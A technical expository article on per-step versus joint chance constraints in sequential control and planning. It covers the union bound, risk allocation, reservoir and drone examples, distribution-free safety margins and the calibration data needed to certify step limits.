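# Joint and Per-Step Chance Constraints in Sequential Decisions: Risk Allocation, the Union Bound and Its Over-Caution

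## A limit on each step and a limit on the whole run

A chance constraint requires a system to stay within some boundary with at least a stated probability. Engineers and planners use one where an absolute guarantee would be impossible or too expensive. A reservoir operator, for example, cannot foresee the rain and can promise only that the water will very probably stay between two levels. When a system acts more than once, the limit can apply to each step separately or to the whole run. Over a hundred steps, a system that meets the per-step limit can run a hundred times the risk that the same limit on the whole run would allow.

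### The system and its risks

Time runs in steps $t = 1, \dots, T$, and the last step $T$ is the horizon. At each step the system is in a state (such as a position and a speed, or a water level) and takes an action. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. The policy is the rule that fixes the actions. It may react to what has happened so far or follow a schedule set in advance. A run, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions from the start to the horizon. Because chance enters at every step, one policy produces many possible runs, each with its own probability. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup and counts a run as safe only if every state in it lies in a given safe set.

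Write $E_t$ for the event that the system is in a forbidden state at step $t$. This is a violation. Where several boundaries apply at once, such as an upper and a lower water level, $E_t$ occurs if the state is beyond any of them. Two probabilities then matter:

$$p_t = P(E_t) \quad \text{(the step risk)}, \qquad P(E_1 \cup E_2 \cup \dots \cup E_T) \quad \text{(the whole-run risk)}.$$

The whole-run risk is the probability of at least one violation during the run. The step risk $p_t$ is the share of all runs that are in violation at step $t$, including runs with earlier violations. It therefore differs from the probability of a first violation at step $t$ and from the probability of a violation at step $t$ given no earlier ones. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, remarked that a chance constraint can be read in different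 ways because its probability may be total or conditional. Here $p_t$ is always the total probability.

A per-step chance constraint, or step limit, caps each step risk:

$$P(E_t) \le \delta_t \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

A joint chance constraint, or whole-run limit, caps the whole-run risk:

$$P(E_1 \cup E_2 \cup \dots \cup E_T) \le \Delta.$$

The second limit is equivalent to requiring that the run be free of violations with probability at least $1 - \Delta$. Schmid and colleagues use $\alpha$ for this required probability of safety, $1 - \Delta$, whereas *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) uses it for the permitted probability of a violation, $\Delta$. Carrying $\alpha = 0.95$ from the first paper to the second would therefore allow a violation with probability up to 0.95 instead of 0.05.

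There is another way to see the difference. Suppose a function $g$ measures how far a state is beyond the boundary, so that it is positive exactly when the state is forbidden. The whole-run limit is then a single constraint on the largest value that $g$ takes during the run:

$$P\left(\max_{t} \, g(x_t) > 0\right) \le \Delta.$$

In their review of chance-constrained optimization, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, Geng and Xie (2019) give this conversion and warn that taking the maximum can destroy structure that made the original constraints easy to handle. The whole-run limit applies to the worst moment of each run, whenever it occurs, while a step limit applies to a moment fixed in advance.

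Step limits are popular largely because they are easier to compute with. To check one, a planner needs only the distribution of the state at a single step. To check a whole-run limit, the planner needs the joint distribution of the states at all $T$ steps, which generally requires a high-dimensional integral or a simulation. Schmid and colleagues give another reason to use step limits for systems with no planned end. Under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so no policy can meet a whole-run limit over an infinite horizon. For a task of finite length, they argue that a guarantee on the entire trajectory is generally more meaningful.

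### Where chance constraints came from

Charnes, Cooper and Symonds devised chance constraints in the 1950s while scheduling the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey. Demand depended on the weather. According to a 1972 account by Charnes and colleagues, the first model was a game against nature, which assumed that the weather would be the worst possible for whatever plan the company chose. This seemed unrealistic. The company's policy was to supply all demand, but some winters could make that impossible, and it had fallen short several times before. So the three looked for a way to write a policy as a rule that holds almost all the time.

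*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) already presented the method as a tool for planning over time, with decision rules that respond to events as they unfold. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, explicitly treated a limit on several constraints at once by restricting the joint probability of a random event with many components. By 1972 Charnes and colleagues were using the names "individual" for limits on single constraints and "joint" for limits on several at once.

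From about 1970 the Hungarian mathematician András Prékopa extended the joint form to random quantities that depend on one another. His convexity theorems cover a large class of distributions, including the normal distribution. When the constraints are linear and the random part is separate from the decisions, the theorems show that the plans meeting a joint constraint form a convex set, so any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Standard optimization methods can then find the best plan without getting stuck at a local optimum, provided that someone can compute the joint probability.

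### What the step risks reveal about the whole run

The step risks alone give an upper limit on the whole-run risk. Let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\mathbb{1}[E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_T] \le \mathbb{1}[E_1] + \dots + \mathbb{1}[E_T] \quad \text{in every run},$$

$$P(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_T) \le p_1 + \dots + p_T \quad \text{on averaging over runs}.$$

The first line holds because a run with no violations gives 0 on both sides, and a run with at least one violation gives 1 on the left and at least 1 on the right. The result is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. The proof doesn't rely on how the steps depend on one another, so the bound holds for independent noise, for a gust that lasts twenty steps, and for a policy that reacts to its own near misses.

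The right-hand side is the expected number of violating steps in a run. The two sides differ only because a run with five violating steps adds five to the count on the right but is only one bad run on the left.

Designers mostly use the bound to choose step limits that add up to at most $\Delta$, so that any system that meets the step limits also meets the whole-run limit. The control method in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) relies on replacing the whole-run limit with step limits in this way. Choosing how to divide $\Delta$ among the steps is called risk allocation.

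There is also a lower limit. The event of at least one violation includes each $E_t$, so it cannot be less probable than the most probable of them. Together:

$$\max_t \, p_t \;\le\; P(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_T) \;\le\; \min\left(1, \; \sum_t p_t\right).$$

This is the Fréchet range, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived such inequalities explicitly in the 1930s. Nobody can narrow it from the step risks alone, because the same step risks can produce either end of the range. Suppose a single random number $U$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decides the whole run. If step $t$ is a violation whenever $U$ is below $p_t$, then a violation at any step implies one at the riskiest step, and the whole-run risk is $\max_t p_t$. Suppose instead that each step has its own stretch of the interval, of length $p_t$, and is a violation when $U$ lands there. The stretches are laid end to end, starting again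 from 0 when the interval runs out. They overlap only once they have covered the whole interval, so the whole-run risk is the smaller of 1 and the sum of the step risks.

### One per cent a step for a hundred steps

If $p_t = 1\%$ at every step and $T = 100$, the whole-run risk can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, so the step risks alone barely constrain it. If the violations are independent, a run has no violations with probability $0.99^{100} = 0.366$, and the whole-run risk is 63.4%.

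| How violations fall | Whole-run risk | Bad runs in 1,000 (average) | Violating steps in a bad run (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 1% | 10 | 100 |
| They are independent | 63.4% | 634 | 1.6 |
| They never coincide | 100% | 1,000 | 1 |

Checking one step at a time cannot distinguish these systems. In each row, about 10 runs in 1,000 violate the constraint at any given step, and the expected number of violations per run is exactly 1.

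A system can meet its limit at every step and still be likely to violate a constraint at some point in the run, which is easy to miss when it is described as "99% safe at every step." If violations are independent and each step has a 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 9.6% over 10 steps, about 63% over 100, and 99.3% over 500. The step limit does not depend on the number of steps $T$, so a longer mission or a finer division of time can raise the whole-run risk without anyone relaxing a requirement.

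The opposite error is to treat the sum of the step risks as the whole-run risk. Suppose the whole-run limit is $\Delta = 1\%$ and a designer, relying on the union bound, allows each of the 100 steps an equal 0.01%. If the violations always coincide, the whole-run risk is only 0.01%, a hundredth of what the limit permits. The system then keeps wider safety margins than it needs, for example by flying further from a wall or holding back more water. How over-cautious the bound is depends heavily on how much the violations overlap. If they are independent, the same step limits give a whole-run risk of 0.995%, almost the full 1%. In systems that move through time, violations at neighbouring steps tend to overlap, because the state at one step carries over into the next. The comparison method in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* uses Boole's inequality, and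 the paper attributes that method's conservatism to ignoring correlations. Schmid and colleagues note that the problem is worst over long horizons.

### Two reservoirs

A hydropower example shows how risk can accumulate unnoticed across steps. In *On probabilistic constraints induced by rectangular sets and multivariate normal distributions*, Van Ackooij, Henrion and colleagues (2009) planned water releases from two connected reservoirs over 32 intervals of 15 minutes. The inflows were random and correlated over time within each reservoir, and the planner had to fix the whole release schedule at the start. Each reservoir had an upper and a lower water-level limit. One plan had to respect each limit in each interval with 90% probability, while a second had to respect all the limits in all the intervals together with 90% probability.

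In a simulation of 100 inflow scenarios, the plan with separate limits worked as intended, and no level limit was broken in more than about 10 scenarios in any one interval. But 68 scenarios broke some limit at some time, and the calculated probability of a run with no violations was 0.32. Under the joint constraint, 10 scenarios broke a limit. The joint constraint took about 3% off the objective, which combined revenue from energy with the value of the water left at the end.

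The figure of 68% is well inside the Fréchet range. Thirty-two independent steps at exactly 10% each would have given 97%. Part of the difference probably comes from violations overlapping in time, since a reservoir's level is a running total of past inflows, and a level that is too high now is likely to be too high 15 minutes later. Part comes from intervals that carried little risk. In the upper reservoir, the simulated violations under this plan occurred in only 15 of the 32 intervals.

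The gap can be smaller. *Joint Chance Constrained Programming for Hydro Reservoir Management*, a related paper by van Ackooij, Henrion and colleagues, models a larger valley over 24 two-hour steps, with inflows that persist from one step to the next and a required probability of 80%. Separate limits on each step led to violations in 29 of 100 simulated runs under one model of the inflows and 35 under another, compared with 20 under both for the joint constraint. The joint plans gave up less than 1% of the objective. With 100 runs, each count has a standard error of four or five, so the size of the excess over 20 is rather uncertain, especially in the first case. It is still far below the near-sevenfold excess in the 2009 study. The planners could not have worked out the whole-run risk from the step limits alone in either valley.

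## Choosing the limit, the horizon and the unit of exposure

Whether a 68% chance of breaking a level limit should worry a reservoir operator depends on what happens when the water passes that level. Guigues and Henrion, in *Joint dynamic probabilistic constraints with projected linear decision rules*, sort a reservoir's constraints in roughly this way. Turbine capacity is a physical limit, so every plan must respect it with certainty. The lowest usable water level may need no constraint, because below it no water reaches the turbines and the model can subtract the lost income from the profit. The upper level may protect empty space kept for floods. Nobody has a good price for using up that space, and a large enough inflow can always fill it, so they give the upper level a probability limit that covers the whole period.

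### Violations that last and violations that pass

An irreversible violation, such as a crash, can happen only once in a run and does much the same harm at step 3 as at step 300. The risk that matters is therefore the whole-run risk, which is the share of runs that contain a violation. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, argue that for a vehicle among obstacles, limiting the risk at each moment controls the risk of a collision during the drive only very indirectly. In a fishery simulated by Schmid and colleagues, the stock almost never recovered once it fell below 13 units, even if all fishing stopped. They therefore required the stock to stay above that level throughout 100 steps with a probability of at least 75%.

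A whole-run limit stops constraining a run after its first violation. In a vehicle simulation by Schmid and colleagues, the optimal policy under such a limit keeps the vehicle out of the forbidden area until it has entered once. The vehicle then crosses the area freely, because the run already counts as unsafe. They conclude that the limit suits tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps and in which further violations no longer matter.

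In a heated room, by contrast, an hour spent more than 2 °C from the target makes the occupants uncomfortable, but the heating then corrects the error. The occupants care about how often this happens. The expected share of violating steps is the average of the step risks, $(p_1 + \dots + p_T)/T$, so a step limit of 1% keeps it at or below 1%. Suppose the temperature settles into normally distributed fluctuations around the target with a standard deviation of 0.78 °C. The room then has about a 1% chance of being outside the 2 °C band on either side of the target at any given hour, which averages about 88 hours a year. To have only a 1% chance of leaving the band at any of the year's 8,760 hourly checks, the controller would have to cut the standard deviation to about 0.41 °C, if the hours are independent. Few owners would pay for that to prevent occasional discomfort.

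A step limit is also stricter than a limit on the average share. An average of 1% would let the controller violate the constraint throughout the 88 hottest hours of the year, whereas a step limit applies to those hours too. Neither limit controls how violations are distributed across runs. If the boiler fails in one winter out of a hundred and the room stays cold until spring, the risk at each step is still only 1%. An owner who minds a winter without heating more than scattered cold hours needs a further limit, for example on the probability that more than 5% of the steps in a run are violations.

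### Systems with no planned end

Noise that never stops is what usually makes a whole-run limit impossible to meet for a system that runs indefinitely. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) gives the basic reason: under Gaussian noise, the next position has a positive probability of falling outside any bounded region, whatever the controller does. The best it can do is aim for the middle. Suppose the region extends five standard deviations of one step's noise to either side. The probability of leaving it is then at least $q = 5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ at every step, so

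$$P(\text{no violation in } T \text{ steps}) \le (1-q)^T \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty.$$

With one step a minute, even a perfect controller has at least a 26% chance of a violation within a year and a 95% chance within ten years.

The general condition depends on sets of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, calls them absorbing sets, while *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) calls them almost-surely invariant. According to a theorem in the survey, the probability of staying forever in a compact (closed and bounded) safe set is zero from every starting state exactly when the safe set contains no absorbing set. Bounded noise often allows such a set to exist. If no gust can push a drone more than a metre and the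 controller can always recover that distance before the next gust, the drone can stay near the middle of a wide corridor forever.

Noise that fades away is another exception. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, write the whole-run risk as the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the first violation occurs at that step. An infinite-horizon limit can be met if this sum stays below $\Delta$, so the terms have to shrink fast enough. They do when the expected squared distance from the target, starting from $x_0$, decays geometrically:

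$$\mathbb{E}\|x_t\|^2 \le c\rho^t\|x_0\|^2 \;\text{ with } \rho < 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{whole-run risk} \le \frac{c\,\|x_0\|^2}{a(1-\rho)}.$$

Here $a$ is the squared distance from the target to the nearest boundary. With $c = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and a start 3% of the way from the target to the boundary, the risk over all time is at most 0.9%. The decay can occur when the noise is proportional to the state, and so vanishes at the target, or when its variance shrinks over time, but not when noise of constant variance is added at every step.

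The objection may also not apply to one-sided boundaries, because the theorem on absorbing sets covers only bounded safe sets. For example, suppose an insurer's reserve starts at 100 units and grows by 1 unit a month on average, with independent normal fluctuations of standard deviation 5. The probability that the reserve ever falls below zero is at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%, because the reserve tends to drift away from the boundary.

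Small model errors can invalidate these exceptions. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) warns that a bound on a model's error over one step does not in general extend to an infinite horizon. For example, a set may be absorbing in the model while the real system leaves it with probability one in a million per step. The model then gives a probability of 1 of staying safe forever, but the true probability is 0.

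In practice, though, naming a finite period usually answers the objection without giving up the whole-run limit, since machines wear out and contracts end. The safety margin also grows slowly with the period. For independent normal noise and a boundary on one side, a whole-run risk of 1% needs a margin of 3.7 standard deviations over 100 steps and 4.8 over 10,000. If violations are mild and the system really has no end, a step limit is the natural choice, since the state can settle into a steady pattern whose step risk never rises. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (2024) uses chance constraints at every step of an endless run and allows unbounded noise.

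### Computation and the case for checking each position

Guigues and Henrion explain that per-step limits are easy to compute with because, when the random part is separate from the decision, a quantile turns each limit into an ordinary inequality. For example, a normally distributed water level stays below the upper level with at least 90% probability if its mean plus 1.28 standard deviations lies below that level. If the objective is linear, the problem can then be solved by linear programming. By contrast, the joint constraint for the same two reservoirs involved a random vector with 64 components.

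Some robotics researchers argue that a step limit is the right requirement for a path. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023), in *Safe Motion Planning with Environment Uncertainty*, object to the usual practice of adding or multiplying collision probabilities along a path. Adding, they write, assumes that collisions at different points are mutually exclusive, and multiplying assumes that they are independent. Either method can be so cautious that the planner rejects every path. They instead check the collision probability at each configuration (the robot's position and heading) against the limit.

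Adding the per-step risks can be far too cautious, but the union bound holds whether or not the events are mutually exclusive. Checking each configuration separately replaces the limit on the path's risk with a weaker requirement, and does not estimate that risk any better. The weaker requirement may be acceptable for a slow robot that can stop and replan. In *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, de Groot, Brito and colleagues (2021) limit the risk at each step for a robot driving among pedestrians, and acknowledge that this gives no useful bound for the full plan. They rely on frequent replanning to deal with later risks as the robot gets closer to them, although each replan also renews the robot's allowance of risk.

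### How low a limit can go

The reservoir study by Van Ackooij and colleagues also shows why we should check that a limit can be met before setting it. They computed the safest possible release plan, ignoring revenue, and found that no plan could keep all the levels within bounds with a probability above 95%. No schedule fixed in advance could therefore have met a whole-run limit of $\Delta = 1\%$.

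Near that ceiling, making the plan safer also reduced the objective sharply. Planning for average inflows gave an objective of about 5.12 million, but all 100 simulated runs violated a level limit. The joint 90% plan lowered that objective by 6% and had violations in 10 runs. The safest plan had violations in 6 runs, and its objective was 35% below that of the joint plan. In the larger valley that van Ackooij and colleagues studied later, the corresponding loss was only 4 to 5%, so the loss has to be calculated for each case. It helps to compute the highest achievable probability before choosing $\Delta$. If that probability is too low for the task, the designer has to change something other than the plan, perhaps by enlarging the reservoir or letting releases respond to the inflows.

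### How risk builds up over steps and runs

If the violations are independent and each step has risk $p$, the whole-run risk is $1 - (1-p)^T$.

| Step risk | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

For small $p$, the whole-run risk depends almost entirely on the expected number of violations, $Tp$, because $1 - (1-p)^T \approx 1 - e^{-Tp}$. The risk is about 1% when $Tp$ is 0.01 and about 63% when $Tp$ is 1. A run ten times as long therefore needs a per-step risk about ten times smaller to stay equally safe.

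The same arithmetic applies to runs. Suppose a delivery robot meets a whole-run limit of 0.01%, which sounds strict, and the operator sends out 10,000 robots or one robot 10,000 times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} = 63.2\%.$$

To keep the chance of any failure across all these runs at 1%, the operator would need a limit of about one in a million per run.

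Runs in a fleet often share software, weather or a map, so their failures may not be independent. If every failure came from one shared fault, the chance of any failure could be as low as 0.01%, but all 10,000 runs would fail together. The expected number of failed runs is 1 whether the failures are independent or shared. An operator who can absorb single accidents but not a mass failure needs to consider common causes separately, since a per-run limit does not control them.

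The meaning of a risk limit also depends on the unit of exposure. A limit of 0.01% per run allows about 0.06% per hour if a run lasts ten minutes, but only 0.001% per hour if it lasts ten hours. Limits per step also depend on the step length, which the engineer chooses. With a limit of 0.1% per step and steps of ten seconds, the union bound guarantees a whole-run risk of at most 36% over an hour. With one-second steps, the step risks can add up to 360%, so the bound guarantees nothing, even for the same robot in the same surroundings. It is safer to state the limit per trip, per hour or per year, and to derive step limits from it once the step length is known.

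Where possible, the horizon should match the task, such as a flight from take-off to landing or the time between recharges. A system without a natural end needs a period chosen by convention, such as a year. The risk allowance then resets each period, so a system that just meets a limit of 1% a year has a 9.6% chance of at least one violation over ten years, if the years are independent. Some training methods also discount later violations, which in effect shortens the horizon.

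### Questions to settle before writing the limit down

A planner may apply the risk limit to each boundary separately or to all of them together. The reservoir plan with separate limits allowed a 10% risk of breaking each of four levels, so the risk of breaking at least one within a single interval could exceed 10%. It also matters whether the limit covers the time between steps, because a fast robot can hit a thin post and be past it by the next check.

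A limit such as "at most 0.01%" is incomplete without a start, an end and a number of repetitions. A usable version might be that, on each trip of at most one hour, the probability that the robot touches anyone between leaving the depot and returning is at most one in a million, with 10,000 trips planned.

The step risks depend on whether a violation ends the run, even when the accidents are identical. Suppose a robot that has not yet crashed has a 0.1% chance of crashing at each of 100 steps, so that the whole-run risk is 9.5%. If the wreck counts as a forbidden state for the rest of the run, the step risk climbs from 0.1% at the first step to 9.5% at the last. A limit on the last step's risk is then the same as a whole-run limit. But the step risks add up to 4.9, because an early crash counts again at every later step, and the union bound is useless. If the run instead ends at the crash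 and later steps count as free of violations, each run has at most one violation. The step risks add up to exactly the whole-run risk of 9.5%, and the union bound has no over-caution.

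## Turning a whole-run limit into step limits

Most planners first replace a whole-run limit with a limit on each step, then replace each step limit with an ordinary constraint that requires the planned path to keep a safety margin from the boundary. The margin grows with the number of steps, slowly if the noise is normally distributed and much faster if only the noise's mean and variance are known.

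### The conversion

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) sets out the standard conversion for a planner that could fly small personal aircraft. It starts from the union bound, with step limits $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T$ that add up to at most the whole-run limit $\Delta$. The planner rejects any plan that breaks a step limit, even if the plan meets the whole-run limit.

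If there are several boundaries, each boundary at each step needs its own share of $\Delta$. A drone that flies between two walls for 100 steps has 200 constraints. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses the simplest choice, an equal split. Ono and colleagues criticise equal splits as needlessly cautious, because allowing more risk helps more at some steps than at others. However, an equal split makes the effect of the horizon easy to see.

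The next task is to turn each step limit into a margin. Take a linear system with normally distributed (Gaussian) noise:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B v_t + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, W).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state and $v_t$ is the planned input. The matrix $A$ describes how the state carries over to the next step, including the effect of any fixed feedback, and $B$ describes the effect of the input. The disturbance $w_t$ is independent from step to step, with mean zero and covariance $W$. If the planner knows the starting state, every later state is normally distributed, with a mean $\bar{x}_t$ and a covariance $\Sigma_t$ that follow

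$$\bar{x}_{t+1} = A\bar{x}_t + B v_t, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = A \Sigma_t A^\top + W, \qquad \Sigma_0 = 0.$$

Now let the boundary be straight, so that the state is allowed when $h^\top x_t \le g$. The vector $h$ gives the direction of the boundary and the number $g$ its position. The quantity $h^\top x_t$ is normal with mean $h^\top \bar{x}_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t = \sqrt{h^\top \Sigma_t h}$, so the step risk is

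$$P(h^\top x_t > g) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g - h^\top \bar{x}_t}{\sigma_t}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. Requiring this risk to be at most $\delta_t$ and solving for the mean gives

$$h^\top \bar{x}_t \;\le\; g - \sigma_t\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_t).$$

A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_t)$ standard deviations with probability $\delta_t$. Multiplying this number by $\sigma_t$ gives the safety margin. The 1.28 standard deviations for the reservoir level correspond to $\delta_t = 10\%$.

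The conversion from a step limit to a margin is exact, because the mean path keeps the margin if and only if the step risk is at most $\delta_t$. All the over-caution in the Gaussian case therefore comes from the union bound and how the planner splits $\Delta$. The conversion also takes little computation. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor*, derive the same inequality for aircraft flight control and note that the covariance does not depend on what the controller chooses. The controller can therefore compute every margin in advance, and the constraints stay linear.

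Obstacles and motor limits are two common complications. An obstacle has several faces, and a vehicle avoids it by being beyond any one of them, so the planner picks a face for each step and keeps the margin from that face. Motor limits matter because feedback reacts to the noise and sometimes commands more thrust than the motors can deliver, and the state is then no longer normally distributed. Ono and colleagues handle this by also limiting the probability of such commands and counting that probability toward the same $\Delta$.

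As an example, suppose that gusts push a drone sideways at each step by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 12 cm. Feedback removes a fifth of the accumulated error before the next gust. Within about ten steps the sideways error settles at

$$\sigma = \frac{12}{\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2}} = 20 \text{ cm}.$$

With $\Delta = 1\%$ and 200 constraints, each constraint gets 0.005%, and the margin is $3.89\sigma$, or 78 cm. In a passage 2 m wide (measured for the drone's centre), this leaves a strip 44 cm wide in the middle for the planned path. Adding motor limits on both sides would double the number of constraints but raise the margin only to 81 cm. Without feedback, the errors would add up from step to step, and the two margins would fill the passage by the fifth step.

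### Longer horizons and unknown tails

The table shows the margin in standard deviations for a single boundary, with $\Delta = 1\%$ split equally over the steps.

| Steps $T$ | Step limit $\Delta/T$ | Normal distribution | Any distribution with one peak | Only mean and variance known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 21 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 67 | 100 |
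| 1,000 | 0.001% | 4.26 | 211 | 316 |

For normal noise, making the horizon a thousand times longer adds less than two standard deviations to the margin. The tails of a normal distribution thin out so fast that a small move away from the boundary makes a violation ten times rarer. In the passage, going from 100 steps to 1,000 would widen the drone's margin from 78 cm to 88 cm, and the drone would still get through.

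The last column uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(X - \mu \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta_t$ gives a margin of $\sigma_t\sqrt{(1-\delta_t)/\delta_t}$. *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021) derives this formula and compares it with the Gaussian one. If the risk is split equally among the steps, the margin is almost exactly $\sigma_t\sqrt{T/\Delta}$, so a horizon a hundred times longer needs a margin ten times wider. Over 100 steps, the two-walled passage would have to be 57 m wide. Halving the time step would widen the margin by another 41%, even if the drone and the wind stayed the same.

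*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter than Cantelli's inequality, so these figures can't be reduced without knowing more about the distribution. The margin is so wide because it has to cover some very strange distributions. To reach the bound at 0.001%, a variable must sit 0.003 standard deviations below its mean almost all the time and jump 316 standard deviations above it once in 100,000 steps. Gusts don't behave like that, though a fault in satellite positioning might. A designer worried about such a fault would struggle to apply the inequality, because it requires the true variance, and almost all of that variance comes from the rare jump. A sample of 2,000 measurements would contain no jump 98% of the time, and the estimated standard deviation would then be close to zero.

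An assumption about the shape of the distribution narrows the margin. If the distribution has a single peak, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality caps the tail at

$$P(X - \mu \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{4}{9(k^2+1)} \qquad \text{for } k > \sqrt{5/3},$$

which gives the fourth column. The margins are about a third smaller than Cantelli's, but they grow with the horizon at the same rate. Priore and Oishi (2023), in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems with a Time Varying Random Control Matrix*, use this inequality to dock one satellite with another. Their case suits it. The manoeuvre has only five steps and 32 constraints, and the whole-run limit is 15%. An equal split would require a margin of $9.7\sigma$, against $2.6\sigma$ for normal noise, which is affordable because in one of their two cases the random error in each thrust's effect on position is only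 about 3%.

It can be hard to show that there is only one peak. Priore and Oishi suggest sampling the outcome and looking at the resulting curve, but a second peak holding one hundred-thousandth of the probability would not show up in an ordinary sample. Priore, Bidram and Oishi (2022), in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems with Time Varying Random Plant Parameters*, warn that when the system's parameters are random, extra peaks become more likely as the horizon grows.

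Several authors advise planners to use as much knowledge of the distribution as they can justify. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) calls Cantelli's inequality excessively conservative for many applications and uses the tightest inequality whose assumptions hold. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) works out power-grid margins for several levels of knowledge, from known symmetry down to the mean and variance alone. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* notes that Cantelli's inequality adds significant conservatism without any benefit when the noise is Gaussian.

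Wrongly assuming normal noise is worse than using too wide a margin, and the error grows with the horizon. Suppose the true distribution is Laplace, which is also symmetric with a single peak but has heavier tails. With one step, the Gaussian margin of $2.33\sigma$ gives a risk of 1.9% instead of 1%, which many users could accept. With 1,000 steps, the margin of $4.26\sigma$ gives a step risk of 0.12% instead of 0.001%. The expected number of violations per run is then 1.2, and if the violations are independent, the whole-run risk is 70%. A long horizon puts the margin far into the tail, where the designer usually has the least evidence about the distribution.

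### The data needed to certify a step limit

A designer who doesn't want to assume a distribution can set the margin from measured errors. Conformal prediction, the usual method, works by ranking. The designer collects $n$ errors that the model made on cases it was not fitted to, and sorts them. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall into any of the $n+1$ gaps around the sorted values. It therefore exceeds the largest recorded error with probability $1/(n+1)$, and it stays below the error of rank

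$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta_t) \rceil$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta_t$. That error becomes the margin.

If $\delta_t$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, the required rank is $n+1$, and there is no such error in the sample. No finite margin is then valid without further assumptions. With an equal split, the designer needs

$$n \ge \frac{T}{\Delta} - 1.$$

For $\Delta = 1\%$, the requirement is 99 errors for a single step, 9,999 for 100 steps and 99,999 for 1,000. Having several boundaries multiplies it again.

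Kushwaha and Biron encountered this limit in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained simulated robots with a safety filter that adjusts each action so that the predicted next state stays inside the boundary. The predictions come from a Koopman model, which uses extra variables to describe a nonlinear system so that its behaviour becomes approximately linear. A margin $\rho$, calibrated on 2,000 held-out transitions, covers the model's error.

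They then worked out what a guarantee for a whole run would take. With 1,000 steps, two constraints and a target of 2%, the level for each step and constraint is

$$\frac{0.02}{1{,}000 \times 2} = 0.001\%.$$

The required rank is 2,001, but there are only 2,000 calibration points, so the margin is infinite. Kushwaha and Biron estimate that they would need about 100,000 points. With 2,000 points, the smallest usable level is about 0.05%, and at that level the union bound gives no guarantee once the number of steps times the number of constraints reaches 2,000. By the same formula, their 2,000 points could support the 2% target with two constraints for at most 20 steps.

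An infinite margin $\rho$ would make the filter's constraint impossible to satisfy, because the predicted next state must clear the boundary by at least $\rho$. Their remark mistakenly describes the constraint as trivially satisfied in that case. In their experiments they instead set the margin at the 95th percentile of the measured errors. At 5% for each step and constraint, a union bound over two constraints reaches 100% after ten steps and so gives no guarantee. They therefore describe the measured errors as a diagnostic and do not claim a certified guarantee for the run.

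The data requirement is harder to meet when each calibration point is a whole recorded trajectory. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on robot navigation among moving obstacles, calibrates a separate error radius for each prediction step from independent recordings of how the obstacles move. It can extend the guarantee to all $N$ steps by calibrating each one at $\alpha/N$, where $\alpha$ is the total allowed risk, but this makes the radii larger. For 100 steps and a 1% limit, it would take 9,999 recordings. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) calibrates on the largest error in each run, which could work with about a hundred recordings, plus some more to weight the steps.

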